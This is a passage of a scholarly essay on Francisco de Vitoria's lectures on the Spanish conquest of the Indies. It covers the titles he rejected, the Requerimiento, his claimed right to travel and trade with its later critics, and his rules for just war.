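On the first point he disagreed with several respected theologians, who held that God will enlighten anyone who does his best, so ignorance of the faith is always a person's own fault. Adrian of Utrecht, later Pope Adrian VI, had added that a man in a state of sin has not done his best, however carefully he inquires. Vitoria answered with the example of Peter and John, who take equal trouble to find out whether a business deal is lawful and make the same mistake. By Adrian's reasoning, Peter is excused because he is in God's grace, but John is to blame because he is not. If Peter then committed some unrelated sin, his honest mistake about the deal would become his fault. Vitoria thought this absurd and held that a person need only make a reasonable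 effort to learn.

He defended the second point by arguing that if Muslims had arrived at the same time and announced their religion in the same way, the Indians would not have had to believe them, because they had no means of guessing which religion was true. Vitoria also doubted that the Spaniards had met the standard of the fourth point. He had heard of no miracles and few examples of holy living, but he had heard of "many scandals and cruel crimes". He allowed that many friars had worked hard, but said that other Spaniards had got in their way.

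Vitoria held that the Spaniards could not justly attack the Indians even if the Indians had heard the best possible case for Christianity and still refused it. A just war must answer a wrong, and people who decline a religion have done the Spaniards no wrong, even if they have sinned against God. Belief is also an act of the will, so a frightened person can only pretend to believe, which Vitoria called a sacrilege. The earlier theologian John Duns Scotus had approved of princes who used threats to convert unbelievers. Vitoria did not contradict him, but said that Scotus must have meant a prince's own subjects, which the Indians were not. Vitoria's defence of their religious freedom therefore depended partly on their political independence.

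### Sins against nature

Other writers accepted that unbelief was no ground for war but made an exception for acts they thought human reason could recognise as wrong without the Bible. They listed cannibalism, incest and sex between men, and said Christian princes could punish these acts with the pope's authority. The archbishop of Florence held this view, as did Pope Innocent IV, who argued from God's punishment of Sodom.

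Vitoria replied that the pope had no jurisdiction over the Indians and so could not authorise anyone to punish them. He also saw no way to limit which sins would justify punishment, since murder is at least as serious as the sexual sins, and theft and fornication also break natural law. If a people could lose its territory for such acts, kingdoms would change hands every day, because every country has many sinners. The pope could not take land from Christians for these sins, even though Christians were guiltier because they knew the acts were wrong. Vitoria also denied that everyone could see that every sin against natural law was wrong. He thought it easier to prove that Christianity is true than that fornication is a sin.

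He also asked the claim's supporters whether the Indians had to accept the pope's punishment. If they did not, the pope had no right to impose it. If they did, they also had to recognise him as their lord, and refusing would be a cause for war, but the same writers denied that it was.

Later in the lecture, Vitoria allowed Spaniards to use force to rescue victims of human sacrifice. He justified this by the victims' need for protection, not by a right to punish sinners.

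### Submission to the king

The sixth claim was that the Indians had chosen Spanish rule. Arriving Spaniards told the Indians that the king had sent them for the Indians' good and urged them to accept him as lord, and the Indians said they were content to do so. Roman law favoured giving effect to an owner's wish to transfer his property. Vitoria rejected this particular consent, but unlike the other claims, he thought consent could give Spain a good title, and he included "true and voluntary choice" in his later list of valid ones.

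Vitoria required three things of a valid choice:

- **No fear.** The Spaniards had asked while armed, and had asked "an unwarlike and timid crowd".
- **No ignorance.** The Indians did not know what they were doing, and perhaps did not even understand what the Spaniards wanted.
- **Agreement of both rulers and people.** The people could not take a new lord without good reason, because this would harm the lords they already had. The lords could not appoint a new prince without the people's assent.

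The last condition follows from what Vitoria had said about public dominium. Because the Indians had true princes, a crowd could not give away a prince's authority as though his office were vacant. But a prince could not hand his people's political power to a foreigner by himself either, because it was not his private property. *Defending Empire* explains that theologians of this school thought a society could transfer civil power only by acting as a single body. A conqueror who won over only the chief or only the townspeople therefore gained no title from their consent.

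These conditions are demanding, and Vitoria did not say who should check whether the Spaniards had met them. He did not discuss an Indian ruler who understood the offer and accepted it because he feared a neighbour more than the Spaniards. A strict reading of the first condition would invalidate that choice, but Vitoria's example is fear of the people making the offer.

### A gift from God

Some people (Vitoria did not know who) said that God had condemned the Indians for their abominations and delivered them to the Spaniards, as He had once delivered the Canaanites to the Jews. Vitoria answered that it was dangerous to believe a prophecy that went against the ordinary law unless miracles confirmed it, and nobody had reported any. Even if God had decided to destroy the Indians, the man who destroyed them would not be innocent, just as the kings of Babylon were guilty of taking Israel into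 captivity although Scripture says they carried out God's plan. He also wished that, unbelief aside, some Christians were not worse sinners than the Indians.

Vitoria closed this part of the lecture by admitting that he had read nothing on the question and had attended no council about it, so others might find a good title in arguments he had rejected. But he warned that if these seven were the only titles, the prospects for the salvation of Spain's princes were poor, or rather those of the advisers they relied on. He then turned to titles that he thought could succeed. For this reason, Davidson (1994), in *The Rights of Indigenous Peoples in Early International Law*, warns against citing Vitoria as an unqualified supporter of indigenous rights. Vitoria had presumed that the Indians were owners "unless cause be shown", which Davidson calls an escape clause.

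### The tests applied to the Requerimiento

Vitoria twice referred to the Requerimiento, the summons that Palacios Rubios drafted in 1513, without naming it, though his audience would have recognised it. In discussing the pope, he mentioned that Spaniards notified the Indians of the pope's lordship and treated refusal to accept it as a ground for war. In discussing consent, he mentioned the invitation to accept the king.

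In Teaching Legal History's English text of *El Requerimiento*, the Spanish speaker tells his listeners that God created one man and one woman, from whom all people descend, and later put Saint Peter in charge of every nation. He says that one of Peter's successors gave "these isles and Terra-firma" to the Spanish monarchs, as certain writings show, "which you can see if you wish". Nearly all the islanders who have heard this have submitted freely, he adds, and his listeners must do the same. They may take the time they need to think it over, but must then acknowledge the Church as ruler of the world and the pope and the Spanish monarchs as their superiors, and let the friars preach.

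If the Indians agree, the Spaniards will leave them their families and lands and will not force them to become Christians. If they refuse, or delay "maliciously", the Spaniards will make war on them, enslave them and take their goods. The speaker says the deaths that follow will be the Indians' own fault, and asks a notary to certify that he has read the summons.

Teaching Legal History includes defiance of conversion among the grounds for death or enslavement, but the speaker in the Requerimiento expressly promises not to compel conversion and threatens the Indians for refusing to submit. Palacios Rubios therefore relied on the pope's grant and on submission to the king, not on refusal of the faith, the fourth of Vitoria's rejected titles. He also did not appeal to the emperor, discovery, the Indians' sins or a special gift from God.

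On Vitoria's view, the grant fails because the pope had no worldly power over the Indians to pass on. The Indians therefore did no wrong by refusing to recognise that power, and without a wrong there is no just war. The listeners did not cause the deaths by refusing a demand that nobody had a right to make. Couto and Montes d'Oca likewise say that, for Vitoria, the whole enterprise rested on false premises. Even a listener who understood every word had only a stranger's assertion that the pope ruled the world. By Vitoria's second point about belief, the listener did not have to accept even Christianity on that basis.

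The submission fails all three conditions. The speaker asks for agreement and threatens slavery in the same speech, so any agreement results from fear. The listeners also could not know what they were accepting. The summons was in Castilian, and Schlager Group's *Requerimiento* adds that Spaniards often read it without an interpreter. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Spanish Requirement*, the friar or notary might read it across a battlefield from a safe distance, where no one could hear it. The introduction to Palacios Rubios's *The Requerimiento* mentions readings to sleeping villages. The speaker also addresses everyone as "you" and does not seek separate agreement from the rulers and the people.

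A better translation would not have solved the problem, because the pope's grant and the Indians' consent conflict as grounds for Spanish rule. The speaker says that the Indians already owe obedience and threatens to do harm to them, "as to vassals who do not obey". Spain needed their consent only if the pope's grant was invalid. Consent would then have been its only ground, but people threatened with punishment as rebels cannot consent freely.

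Vitoria thought that Christians had a right to preach in the Indies, so he would have objected less to the summons if it had demanded only that the Indians allow preaching. But he would still have required the Spaniards to reason with the Indians first, and to leave them alone if they listened and were not persuaded.

The Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* calls the summons less a legal document than a ceremonial object that justified Spanish brutality. This fits the way Spaniards often read it aloud, but the notary's certificate had a legal purpose. It gave the conqueror a record that he had made the demand and the Indians had refused it. The record fails Vitoria's tests because it doesn't show that Spain had a right to make the demand or that the Indians understood it.

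| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The emperor is lord of the world | Does natural, divine or human law make him so? | No law does, and jurisdiction would not be ownership |
| The pope granted the lands | Did he have worldly power over non-Christians? | No, so he had nothing to grant |
| Spain discovered the lands | Did they lack an owner? | No; the claim works only for ownerless things |
| The Indians refused the faith | Did the refusal wrong the Spaniards? | No, even where it was a sin |
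| The Indians sinned against nature | Did the pope or Christian princes have jurisdiction over them? | No |
| The Indians submitted to the king | Did rulers and people both agree, without fear or ignorance? | No, though a free choice would count |
| God gave the Indies to Spain | Did miracles confirm it, and would it excuse the conqueror? | No to both |
| The Requerimiento | Was the pope's grant good, or the submission valid? | Neither |

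## The right to travel and trade

Vitoria called the first title that might have succeeded "natural society and fellowship". He meant that human beings form one society by nature, and that they kept some claims on one another when they divided the world into countries. He drew four claims from this:

1. Spaniards may travel to the Indies and stay there, provided they do no harm to the natives.
2. They may trade there, so long as they do no harm to the country. They may bring in goods that the Indians lack and take away gold, silver or whatever else the Indians have in plenty. Indian princes may not stop their subjects from trading with them, and the princes of Spain may not stop the trade either.
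3. Where the Indians let other foreigners dig for gold on common land or fish for pearls, Spaniards may do the same, so long as the citizens and other inhabitants do not suffer by it.
4. Children born there to resident Spanish parents may become citizens if they wish. So may adults who settle by marriage, or in any other way by which foreigners usually become citizens.

Vitoria required new citizens to accept the same burdens as everyone else, and did not mention harm in this case. A Spaniard who settled in an Indian town would therefore, unlike an encomendero, owe it the same dues as his neighbours.

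Vitoria claimed only a narrow right to trade. He objected to princes who prevented their subjects from trading, but he did not say that an Indian who owned gold had to sell it. Such a duty would have been hard to reconcile with his argument that the Indians were true owners.

Hospitality to strangers was an ancient duty, and Saint Augustine had suggested that refusing passage might be wrong enough to justify a war. But according to *Defending Empire*, Vitoria seems to have been the first to turn this duty into a general right that strangers hold under both natural law and the law of nations.

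### What counts as harm, and who decides

Vitoria did not define harm. He would certainly have included robbery and killing, but it is less clear whether he would have included an exhausted goldfield, or local craftsmen who lost their living to imported goods.

Koskenniemi (2011) explains in *Empire and International Law* that Vitoria, in his classroom teaching on commerce, held that force and fraud make any exchange unjust and counted silence about a known defect as fraud. A merchant who bought goods cheaply and sold them at a high price only for gain risked mortal sin. But a merchant who carried goods from where they were plentiful to where they were scarce served the community and could take a profit. The trade Vitoria described in the Indies was of this useful kind.

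Vitoria also taught that the just price of a good depends on how people value it at the place and time of sale. A Spaniard could therefore justly buy gold from an Indian at a low price if gold was cheap there. Koskenniemi adds that the Salamanca theologians did not trust this standard where there were too few buyers or sellers, and that they wanted the king to set the price of necessities. Vitoria did not apply any of this to the Indies. But the monopoly of American trade that he let the pope grant to Spaniards would have left the Indians with only one nation of European buyers.

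Vitoria also did not say who should judge whether the visitors had done harm. In his proofs he assumed they had not, with phrases such as "so we suppose". Earlier in the same lecture he had spoken of massacres and plunder, so he knew the assumption was doubtful. He could still make it because he was asking how the Indians might lawfully have come under Spanish rule, not how they actually had.

Osborne (2017), in *Francisco de Vitoria on the Law of Nations*, explains that for Vitoria a ruler whom foreigners have seriously wronged must judge his own case, because no higher court exists. The king of Spain would therefore judge whether the Indians had wrongly refused his subjects. By the same reasoning, an Indian king could judge whether the Spaniards had harmed his people, and the two kings could honestly reach opposite conclusions.

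Vitoria made one remark that gave hosts more room to refuse. He said that Spaniards would offend against justice and charity if they kept French merchants out "not for the good of Spain" but to deny the French some advantage. This implies that a ban for the good of the country could be just. Francisco Suárez later wrote that a prince gives cause for war if he denies transit or commerce "without reasonable cause". Neither of them discussed when a refusal would be reasonable, as Osborne notes, so neither settled whether an Indian ruler could close a port.

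### The fourteen proofs

Vitoria gave fourteen proofs of the right to travel, some only a line or two long. They draw on Roman law, Virgil, the Bible and simple logic.

Three of Vitoria's arguments for the right to travel concern hospitality. He said that all nations think it inhumane to treat visitors badly without some special cause. He quoted the lines in Virgil's *Aeneid* in which storm-driven Trojans ask what country is so barbarous that it drives them off its beach. He also quoted Christ's rebuke, "I was a stranger and ye took me not in." These arguments are good evidence that people admired hospitality and despised those who refused it, but not that a host who turns a stranger away has taken something that belongs to the stranger. Virgil is also an awkward authority for Vitoria, because the queen of Carthage replies that she has to guard her borders since her kingdom is new and in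 difficulty, and then welcomes the Trojans by choice.

Two of Vitoria's proofs start from the original common ownership of the earth. He argued that in the beginning everything was common and anyone could travel wherever he liked, and that people did not intend to end their dealings with one another when they divided the land. Roman law also treated the sea, rivers and harbours as common to all, and let ships from anywhere moor there.

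If this argument works, the right to travel is older than any kingdom and no king can abolish it. But nobody knows what the first owners meant to keep in common. The division of property allowed a farmer to shut strangers out of a field that had once been open to everyone, and Vitoria did not explain why a people may not do the same with its territory. He might have replied that a traveller can walk round a field but not round a kingdom, but that would support only a right to pass through, not a right to stay.

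Five proofs rest on the assumption that the Spaniards do no harm:

- Anything is lawful if no law prohibits it and it does not hurt others.
- Banishment is a grave punishment, so nobody may impose it on strangers who have done nothing wrong.
- Keeping people out as enemies is an act of war, and the Indians had no just war against harmless visitors.
- Natural and divine law permit the journey, and a human law that forbade it without cause would be void.
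- If the Spaniards are not the Indians' subjects, the Indians cannot keep them away. If they are subjects, the Indians must treat them well.

At most, these arguments show that a Spaniard who lands on an open coast does nothing wrong, but they leave open whether the coast's ruler may close it. A banished man loses his home, but a newcomer refused entry loses nothing he already had. A ruler can also refuse people without regarding them as enemies. The argument about human law assumes that nature gives foreigners a right to enter, which is what Vitoria was trying to prove. If a ruler could not keep out foreigners, no king in Europe could have controlled his borders. In his lecture on war, Vitoria himself held that a prince has authority over foreigners to stop them from harming others.

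Two more proofs appeal to love. Vitoria argued that friendship between human beings is natural, since every animal loves its own kind. He also argued from the parable of the Good Samaritan that everyone is a neighbour, so the Indians must love the Spaniards and may not exclude them without cause. But a man who refuses to lend his neighbour a ladder may be unkind, and the neighbour still may not break into his shed to take it. Vitoria needed to show that an unloving refusal also violates a right, and the parable does not show this. The Samaritan rescues a traveller whom robbers have left half dead, and most Spaniards who arrived in the Indies were not in such need.

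The last two proofs compare the Spaniards with other foreigners. Vitoria argued that the French could not lawfully stop harmless Spaniards from travelling or living in France, nor could Spaniards stop the French in Spain, so the Indians could not stop the Spaniards either. He added that the Indians admitted other Indian peoples from everywhere and would wrong the Spaniards by excluding them. He gave no evidence for this, and a people might have good reason to treat armed strangers from overseas differently from neighbours it knew.

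Vitoria treated Indians and Europeans as equals when he compared an Indian ruler with the king of France, as he had when he imagined the Indians discovering Spain. But the rule must then bind Europeans as well as Indians. *Defending Empire* points out that it would have given the French as much right to make war on Charles V as Charles had to make war on the Indians, and that it conflicted with the laws and practice of Castile. Koskenniemi recalls Spain's expulsion of its own Jews in 1492. Vitoria could have answered that Castile was in the wrong, but he did not.

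### From travel to trade

Vitoria supported the right to trade mainly by referring back to the right to travel. He added four short arguments:

- The law of nations apparently lets foreigners trade if they do no hurt to citizens.
- Divine law permits trade.
- An Indian ruler must love the Spaniards, so he may not keep them from a profit that costs his people nothing.
- Nobody should do to others what he would not want done to himself.

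*Defending Empire* calls the step from a right of passage to a right of trade shaky. A traveller asks only that nobody hinder him, but a merchant needs someone to deal with him. In the eighteenth century the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel classed the obligation to trade with other nations as "imperfect", like a duty of generosity, which people have in general but no particular person can enforce. He wrote that the Spaniards who attacked the Americans for refusing to trade were trying to disguise their own "insatiable avarice".

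Vitoria's wording gives him a partial defence. If a prince forbids willing subjects to sell, the foreign merchant already has someone to trade with and, like the traveller, asks only that the prince not interfere. The defence fails if the people as a whole, or the owners of the goods, do not want to trade.

### A rule made by most of mankind

Vitoria also argued from the agreement of most of the world, his other source for the law of nations, so that this argument did not depend on proving that nature itself gives strangers these rights. He thought such agreement sufficient to make a rule law, especially where the rule serves the common good. He supposed that after the Creation or the Flood most of mankind had decided that ambassadors should be inviolable, that the sea should be common and that prisoners of war should become slaves. If they had also thought it desirable that nobody should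 drive out strangers, this would be law "even though the rest of mankind objected".

Osborne quotes an earlier lecture, *On Civil Power*, to show where Vitoria thought such a law got its authority. Vitoria said there that the whole world is in a sense one commonwealth, which can make laws that are just and suitable for everyone, and that no kingdom may choose to ignore them.

Vitoria assumed that most of mankind had agreed on how strangers should be treated, but he offered no evidence, and in 1539 nobody could have checked. Soto thought that the law of nations needed no assembly to make it, because people could work out by reason what it required. If so, the rule binds people because it is reasonable, and how many people agreed to it matters little.

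The argument also fits badly with what the Salamanca theologians had said against Spain's other titles. Vitoria had said that human law could not settle the Indians' case, and a rule that gets its force from a majority decision is a kind of human law. The Indians would have had no more part in making it than in making the laws of Castile. Soto had objected to the idea of an elected world ruler because the discovery of new peoples would have cancelled the vote, and his objection seems to apply to an ancient decision about strangers as well.

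Vitoria could have replied that the Indians had always belonged to the commonwealth of the world, whether they knew it or not, and that in any commonwealth a majority may bind the rest for the common good. He could also have said that making people accept a ruler demands much more of them than making them admit visitors. This answer is reasonable if the rule that visitors must be admitted benefits everyone, including those who object to it, but any Indians who kept the Spaniards out would have disputed that admitting them was a benefit.

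Enslaving prisoners of war is an uncomfortable example, because Vitoria also held that people are free by nature. Osborne notes that Vitoria believed Christians had by custom given up enslaving one another in war. So a group of peoples could set aside a rule of the law of nations among themselves. Vitoria did not ask whether the peoples of the Americas had their own customs about foreigners.

Koskenniemi finds Vitoria "frustratingly unclear" about what kind of law this was. Vitoria sometimes described it as a law enacted by the whole world and sometimes as what natural reason had established among all nations. In his ordinary course he called the difference a matter of terminology. Osborne thinks Vitoria followed an old view that long-standing custom implies consent. If that is right, what nations do is evidence of the law, and their practice on gold and fishing contradicted his position.

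### Invaders, gold and fish

Melchor Cano, Vitoria's pupil, criticised the argument from travel in 1546, the year Vitoria died. Cano accepted that Spaniards might have rights as travellers or even as ambassadors. But he said that they had gone to America as conquerors, and that nobody would call Alexander the Great a traveller.

Osborne reads Cano as accepting the right and denying only that it covered the Spaniards. *Defending Empire* also attributes to him the view that no law could sensibly forbid a prince to control the passage of foreigners through his lands, which would be an objection to the right itself. Vitoria could easily have answered the objection that the Spaniards came as conquerors, since he gave the right only to visitors who did no harm. But he would then have conceded most of what Cano wanted, because an army that arrived to conquer could not claim this title, however the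 Indians received it.

According to Koskenniemi, Las Casas and the Jesuit Luis de Molina objected that no European nation would let large numbers of armed foreigners enter freely. He quotes a passage in which Las Casas allows a ruler, for the sake of peace, to refuse entry to anyone who wants to settle and trade in his territory. Las Casas therefore left it to the ruler to decide whether newcomers threatened his people.

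Osborne reports that Domingo de Soto defended at length the right of beggars to cross borders and beg, so long as they did no injury. But in the passage that *Defending Empire* quotes from his treatise on justice, Soto argues that the law of nations has divided the regions of the earth, and that foreigners may not take a region's gold "without the consent of those who live there", even if the inhabitants hold it in common. The French could not enter Spain for that purpose, and Spaniards could not enter France. Soto meant by "common" that the gold belonged jointly to the people who lived there, whereas Vitoria had meant that it was open to anyone. *Defending Empire* concludes that on Soto's view the Spaniards had been mining illegally and ought to return what they had taken.

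Vitoria gave two arguments for letting Spaniards dig for gold. The first, equal treatment, applies only where the Indians already let other foreigners dig. The second applies the Roman rule about ownerless things to gold still in the ground, which would let Spaniards dig even in a country that had never admitted a foreign miner. Soto's objection does less damage to the first argument than to the second, because a people that admits foreigners to its goldfields has at least consented to some foreign mining.

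Vitoria could have argued that a people's public dominium over its territory does not make it the owner of everything underground, just as he had argued that an emperor with jurisdiction over the world would not own it. But the same reasoning would have allowed the French to mine in Castile.

Molina rejected more of Vitoria's argument than Soto had. Vitoria had used Roman law to argue that waterways and minerals were common to all. Molina replied that in practice everyone treats them as the property of a political community, and he gave the example of the Crown in Spain and Portugal, which kept foreigners from fishing for sea-carp near its shores. Osborne observes that on Vitoria's view the fish would seem to be common, and no government could regulate fishing.

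Molina concluded that a people may bar foreigners from using what its members hold in common, and may refuse to trade with them. It may also trade with one nation and refuse another, which contradicts Vitoria's complaint that the Indians admitted other foreigners. Molina made an exception for someone in great need, who may use what he needs even against the owner's will.

Molina worked out these limits in commentaries of 1574 and 1593, which Teixeira (2021), in *Luis de Molina on iura peregrinandi, degendi ac comercii*, discusses together with the French presence in Brazil. Portugal claimed Brazil, so a general right to travel and trade would have been very useful to French merchants there. This may help explain why Molina, who taught in Portugal, wanted to limit the right, but it does not weaken his argument.

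Vitoria and Molina could have agreed that a people who turned peaceful merchants away for no reason were behaving badly, but Vitoria counted the refusal as an injury to the merchants and Molina did not. Whether it was an injury was decisive for Vitoria because he held that only an injury can justify a war.

### What a host may refuse

In 1672 the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued that the host country decides whom to admit. *Defending Empire* reports that he compared a country with private property and wrote that natural fellowship cannot deprive an owner of the final say over who shares it. He called it "crude indeed" to give everyone the same right of entry regardless of how many came or why. He also denied that a right to travel could have survived the division of the earth. In his view, the law of nations began only with that division and governs relations between peoples, not the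 conduct of individuals before states existed.

Pufendorf therefore let each state decide, by its own customs, whether to admit foreigners, except those whose reasons for coming were "necessary and deserving of sympathy". Refugees had a claim on charity, but they had to accept the government of the country that took them in. The Spaniards were not refugees and had not accepted the Indians' government.

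Letting the host decide settles who judges harm, and the host need not wait until visitors have done some. It also allows a ruler to shut out harmless people for bad reasons. Pufendorf and Vitoria were closer on settlement than they seem, since Vitoria too required settlers who became citizens to accept the burdens of the place.

Immanuel Kant took a position between them in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that hosts may not treat a stranger as an enemy merely for arriving, so long as he behaves peacefully. They may turn him away if they can do so without causing his death. The stranger has a right to visit and to offer to deal with the inhabitants, but he needs a special agreement with them to stay as a guest.

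Like Vitoria, Kant appealed to the common possession of the earth's surface, but he derived a much weaker right from it. On his view, a Spaniard could land and propose to trade, but the Indians could refuse. Kant complained that for Europe's commercial states, visiting a foreign land amounted to conquering it.

### A human right to free trade

Some scholars of business ethics now read Vitoria as an early defender of a human right to free trade, which they separate from the question of the conquest. On their reading, everyone has this right by nature, and a state must give a good reason for restricting it. The right is also subject to justice, so it does not cover exchanges that one party makes under force or in ignorance. People who trade recognise each other as free owners, since otherwise one of them could take what he wanted. One such interpretation puts Vitoria closer to open borders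 than to restrictions on migration.

Much in the lecture supports this. Vitoria connected trade with travel, residence and citizenship, and his rule bound the princes of Spain as well as those of the Indies. But he also implied that a country may exclude merchants for its own good, and he allowed the pope to give one nation a monopoly on the American trade. These exceptions make "free trade" a misleading name for his position. Koskenniemi views the same ideas much less favourably. He thinks the Salamanca theologians' theory of private property and exchange gave Europe a legal language for its "informal empire" over the rest of the world.

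The business-ethics reading also leaves out what Vitoria used the right for. People usually invoke a human right against a government, often their own, but Vitoria introduced the right to trade in order to explain how the Indians might lawfully have lost their independence. If an Indian ruler turned a Spanish merchant away, the king of Spain could treat this as a wrong and seek redress, ultimately by war. Pufendorf also objected to this, because it allowed states to wage war over the private rights of travellers.

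## When refusal of trade could justify war

If refusing foreigners without cause injures them, they may seek redress. In the January lecture, Vitoria set out steps the Spaniards could take, each with its own condition, rather than allowing war at once. In the June lecture, he gave the general rules that would apply if war followed.

### From persuasion to conquest

Suppose that an Indian ruler will not let Spaniards land or trade. According to Vitoria, they could respond in this order:

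1. They must first reason with the Indians, and show by their conduct as well as their words that they have come as peaceful guests.
2. If the Indians still refuse and turn to force, the Spaniards may defend themselves.
3. If they cannot be safe in any other way, they may build forts.
4. If they have suffered a wrong, they may go to war over it, but only on their sovereign's authority.
5. If they have tried everything else and are still not safe, they may seize the Indians' cities and subject them.
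6. If they have done all they can to reassure the Indians, and the Indians still try to destroy them, they may treat them as "forsworn enemies". They may then take goods and captives, depose the rulers and appoint new ones, in proportion to the wrong.

Vitoria justified seizing cities by quoting Saint Augustine's remark that the purpose of war is peace and safety. He inferred that a side fighting lawfully may do whatever it must to obtain them. For the last step he relied on the law of nations, by which captured goods belong to the captor, and on the doctrine that a prince fighting a just war becomes the judge of his enemies. All this would be lawful against Christians, he said, and the Indians "ought not to hold a better position merely because they are unbelievers". He had used the same comparison with Christians to defend the Indians' ownership.

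It is not clear whether a peaceful refusal would justify war. In the sequence Vitoria sets out, the Spaniards take up arms only after the Indians have turned to force. But he does not mention force in his argument for war. He reasons that Indians who deny the Spaniards their rights under the law of nations wrong them, and that the Spaniards may fight if necessary to preserve those rights. By that argument, the Spaniards could justly fight a ruler who closed his harbour but hurt nobody.

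The steps that depend on safety have a different problem, since visitors with ships can usually make themselves safe by leaving. Vitoria did not consider this in January, but his June lecture suggests what he would have said. In it he asked whether a man attacked by a robber may strike back if he could run away instead. The archbishop of Florence thought he had to run. The Church lawyer Panormitanus excused a man from running if flight would disgrace him, but did not excuse a monk or a peasant. Bartolus held that nobody has to run, and Vitoria thought this opinion safe to follow.

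The comparison helps the Spaniards only if they had as much right to be in Indian territory as the robber's victim has to be on the road. Without that right, visitors who stay and fortify their camp after the ruler tells them to leave are causing the danger they complain of. So any weakness in Vitoria's proofs of the right to travel also weakens his case for building forts and capturing cities.

Vitoria also called the Spaniards ambassadors of the Christian peoples. Since the law of nations protects ambassadors, he concluded that the Indians owed them at least a friendly hearing. This demand is modest, because an ambassador's immunity protects him from harm but does not oblige his host to accept what he proposes.

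Finally, Vitoria held that this title did not allow the Spaniards to use guile or fraud, or to look for "imaginary causes of war". If the Indians let them trade in peace, the Spaniards had no more claim to the Indians' goods than to those of Christians. At the end of the lecture he argued that Spain would not have to give up its trade even if none of its titles were good, because the Indians had plenty of things to barter, and the Portuguese did a large and profitable trade with similar peoples without subjecting them. If he was right about the Portuguese, the Spaniards would seldom need a conquest to preserve their right to trade.

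### Fear of armed strangers

Vitoria made a large exception for Indians who were afraid. He described them here as timid by nature and "dull and stupid", a less favorable view than in his earlier account of their institutions. But his reason for the exception would apply to any people in their position. The Spaniards were "strange in garb and armed and much more powerful than themselves", so the Indians could reasonably remain afraid however sincerely the Spaniards promised peace.

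If frightened Indians banded together to drive the Spaniards out, or even to kill them, the Spaniards could defend themselves with as little damage as possible, but had to stop once they were safe. They could not kill the defeated Indians, take their goods or seize their cities, because the Indians were innocent.

Vitoria did not say how long fear excuses the Indians' resistance. He allowed the harshest step only to Spaniards who had used "all diligence" to reassure them, but he did not specify how many assurances or how much time this required. The Indians feared the Spaniards' weapons, which promises would not remove, and a new fort on the shore would give them another reason for fear. If a people may resist for as long as its fear is reasonable, the Spaniards could hardly ever have been justified in taking the harshest step while they stayed armed. A conqueror could answer that he had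 promised peace often enough and that the Indians were now acting from hostility rather than fear, and Vitoria left that judgement to him.

Vitoria thought that such a war could be just on both sides, because the Spaniards would have right on their side and the Indians would have invincible ignorance. In June he was more exact, saying that only one side can really be in the right, but that the other does not sin if its mistake is honest and unavoidable. The distinction mattered in practice because a victor may punish the guilty but not those who were honestly mistaken.

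Vitoria's example was Burgundy, which both the emperor Charles V and the king of France claimed. In January he said that the emperor's right to it was certain, so the emperor could fight for it, while the French could defend it because they honestly believed it was theirs. In June he used Burgundy again but asked his audience to suppose that the title was doubtful, in which case the emperor could not try to take it by force.

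### A wrong received

In the June lecture Vitoria rejected three causes of war before he accepted one. He held that difference of religion is not a just cause. The wish to extend an empire is not one either, because both sides could then have an equally good cause, so both would be innocent and neither could lawfully kill the other. A prince's glory or profit is also not a just cause, because he holds his authority from the state, and spending his subjects' lives and money on his own gain treats them as slaves.

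Vitoria held that the "single and only just cause" for starting a war is to have suffered a wrong. He argued that there can be no punishment without fault, and that a prince has no more authority over foreigners than over his own subjects, whom he may not kill unless they have done wrong.

Vitoria held that a ruler may not go to war over slight wrongs, because war brings slaughter, fire and devastation, just as he may not execute or banish his own people for every offence. Vitoria did not say whether a refusal to trade was a slight wrong. A merchant whom a ruler turns away loses a voyage and a profit, which seems slight compared with the destruction of a city. Vitoria might have replied that exclusion is serious, since in January he had called banishment a form of capital punishment. That argument would apply more easily to a refusal to let someone stay in the country than to a refusal to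 let him trade there.

Vitoria held that anyone may defend himself and his property against attack, but only a state or its prince may go on to avenge the wrong. By a state he meant a community complete in itself, with its own laws, council and magistrates, such as Castile or Venice. The duke of Alba could not start a war, because his lands were part of Castile. By the same rule, a Spanish captain in the Indies could not start one, but an Indian prince whose people had their own laws and magistrates could. Vitoria allowed an exception for necessity, as when a king neglects to redress a wrong that one duke has done to another. A captain an ocean away from his king might have pleaded this exception, but only after the king had failed to act.

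Vitoria held that a prince's belief that his cause is just is not always enough to justify a war. Princes nearly always believe this, so if belief were enough, nearly every war would be just on both sides, including the wars of the Turks against Christians. Vitoria therefore required the prince to examine the matter with great care, listen to those who oppose the war on grounds of equity, and consult good and wise people who speak without anger or greed. He thought the decision should not rest with the king alone, or even with a few advisers, and that a councillor who could have stopped an unjust war by looking into it shares the blame.

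Ordinary soldiers had less of a duty to examine whether a war was just. A man convinced that a war is unjust must not fight in it, even if his prince orders him to and even if he is mistaken. But a man with no place in the council may trust his superiors' judgment unless the signs of injustice are obvious. If he is merely in doubt, he should serve. Adrian of Utrecht had said he should not, but Vitoria answered that doubting a war is different from doubting one's duty to serve in it, just as a court officer may doubt that a sentence is just and still know that he must carry it out.

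The rule on doubt was stricter for princes. If both sides have good reasons, the one in lawful possession keeps what he has, and the other may not use force. No judge would evict a possessor on a doubtful claim, and if princes could seize land on such a claim, they would fight over it endlessly.

Vitoria framed this rule for disputes over provinces, but his reasons are general. They seem to allow a ruler who has always controlled a harbour to keep foreigners out if learned men disagree about their right to enter. Learned men did disagree by 1546, when Cano attacked the argument from travel. After that, a king who followed Vitoria's rules could hardly have called the right of commerce certain unless he thought Cano's objection frivolous.

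Vitoria also held that a prince with a just cause may still have to refrain from war. If the king of France had a right to Milan but could retake it only by ruining both France and Milan, he would have to leave it alone, because a war has to be for the good of one or the other. By this rule, a war that devastated a province to open its market would be unlawful even if the merchants were in the right.

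### What the victor may take

Vitoria held that a state fighting a just war may do whatever its defence requires, except deliberately kill the innocent. He presumed that children were innocent even in a war with the Turks, and so were women, farmers, clergy, peaceful townspeople and foreign visitors, unless someone showed otherwise. An army may storm a fortress knowing that its cannon will kill some innocent people inside, but only if it cannot fight the just war in any other way. It should not attack if there are many innocent people inside and few guilty ones, or if taking the fortress would make little difference to the war. Vitoria also rejected the argument that soldiers could kill the sons of Muslim enemies because they would grow up to fight. He thought it "intolerable that any one should be killed for a future fault".

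The rules on property are looser. An army may seize weapons and ships from anyone on the enemy side, and may burn innocent farmers' crops if that is necessary to weaken the enemy. If it can win without robbing the farmers, it should leave them alone. In a war that drags on indefinitely, it may take property from the guilty and innocent alike.

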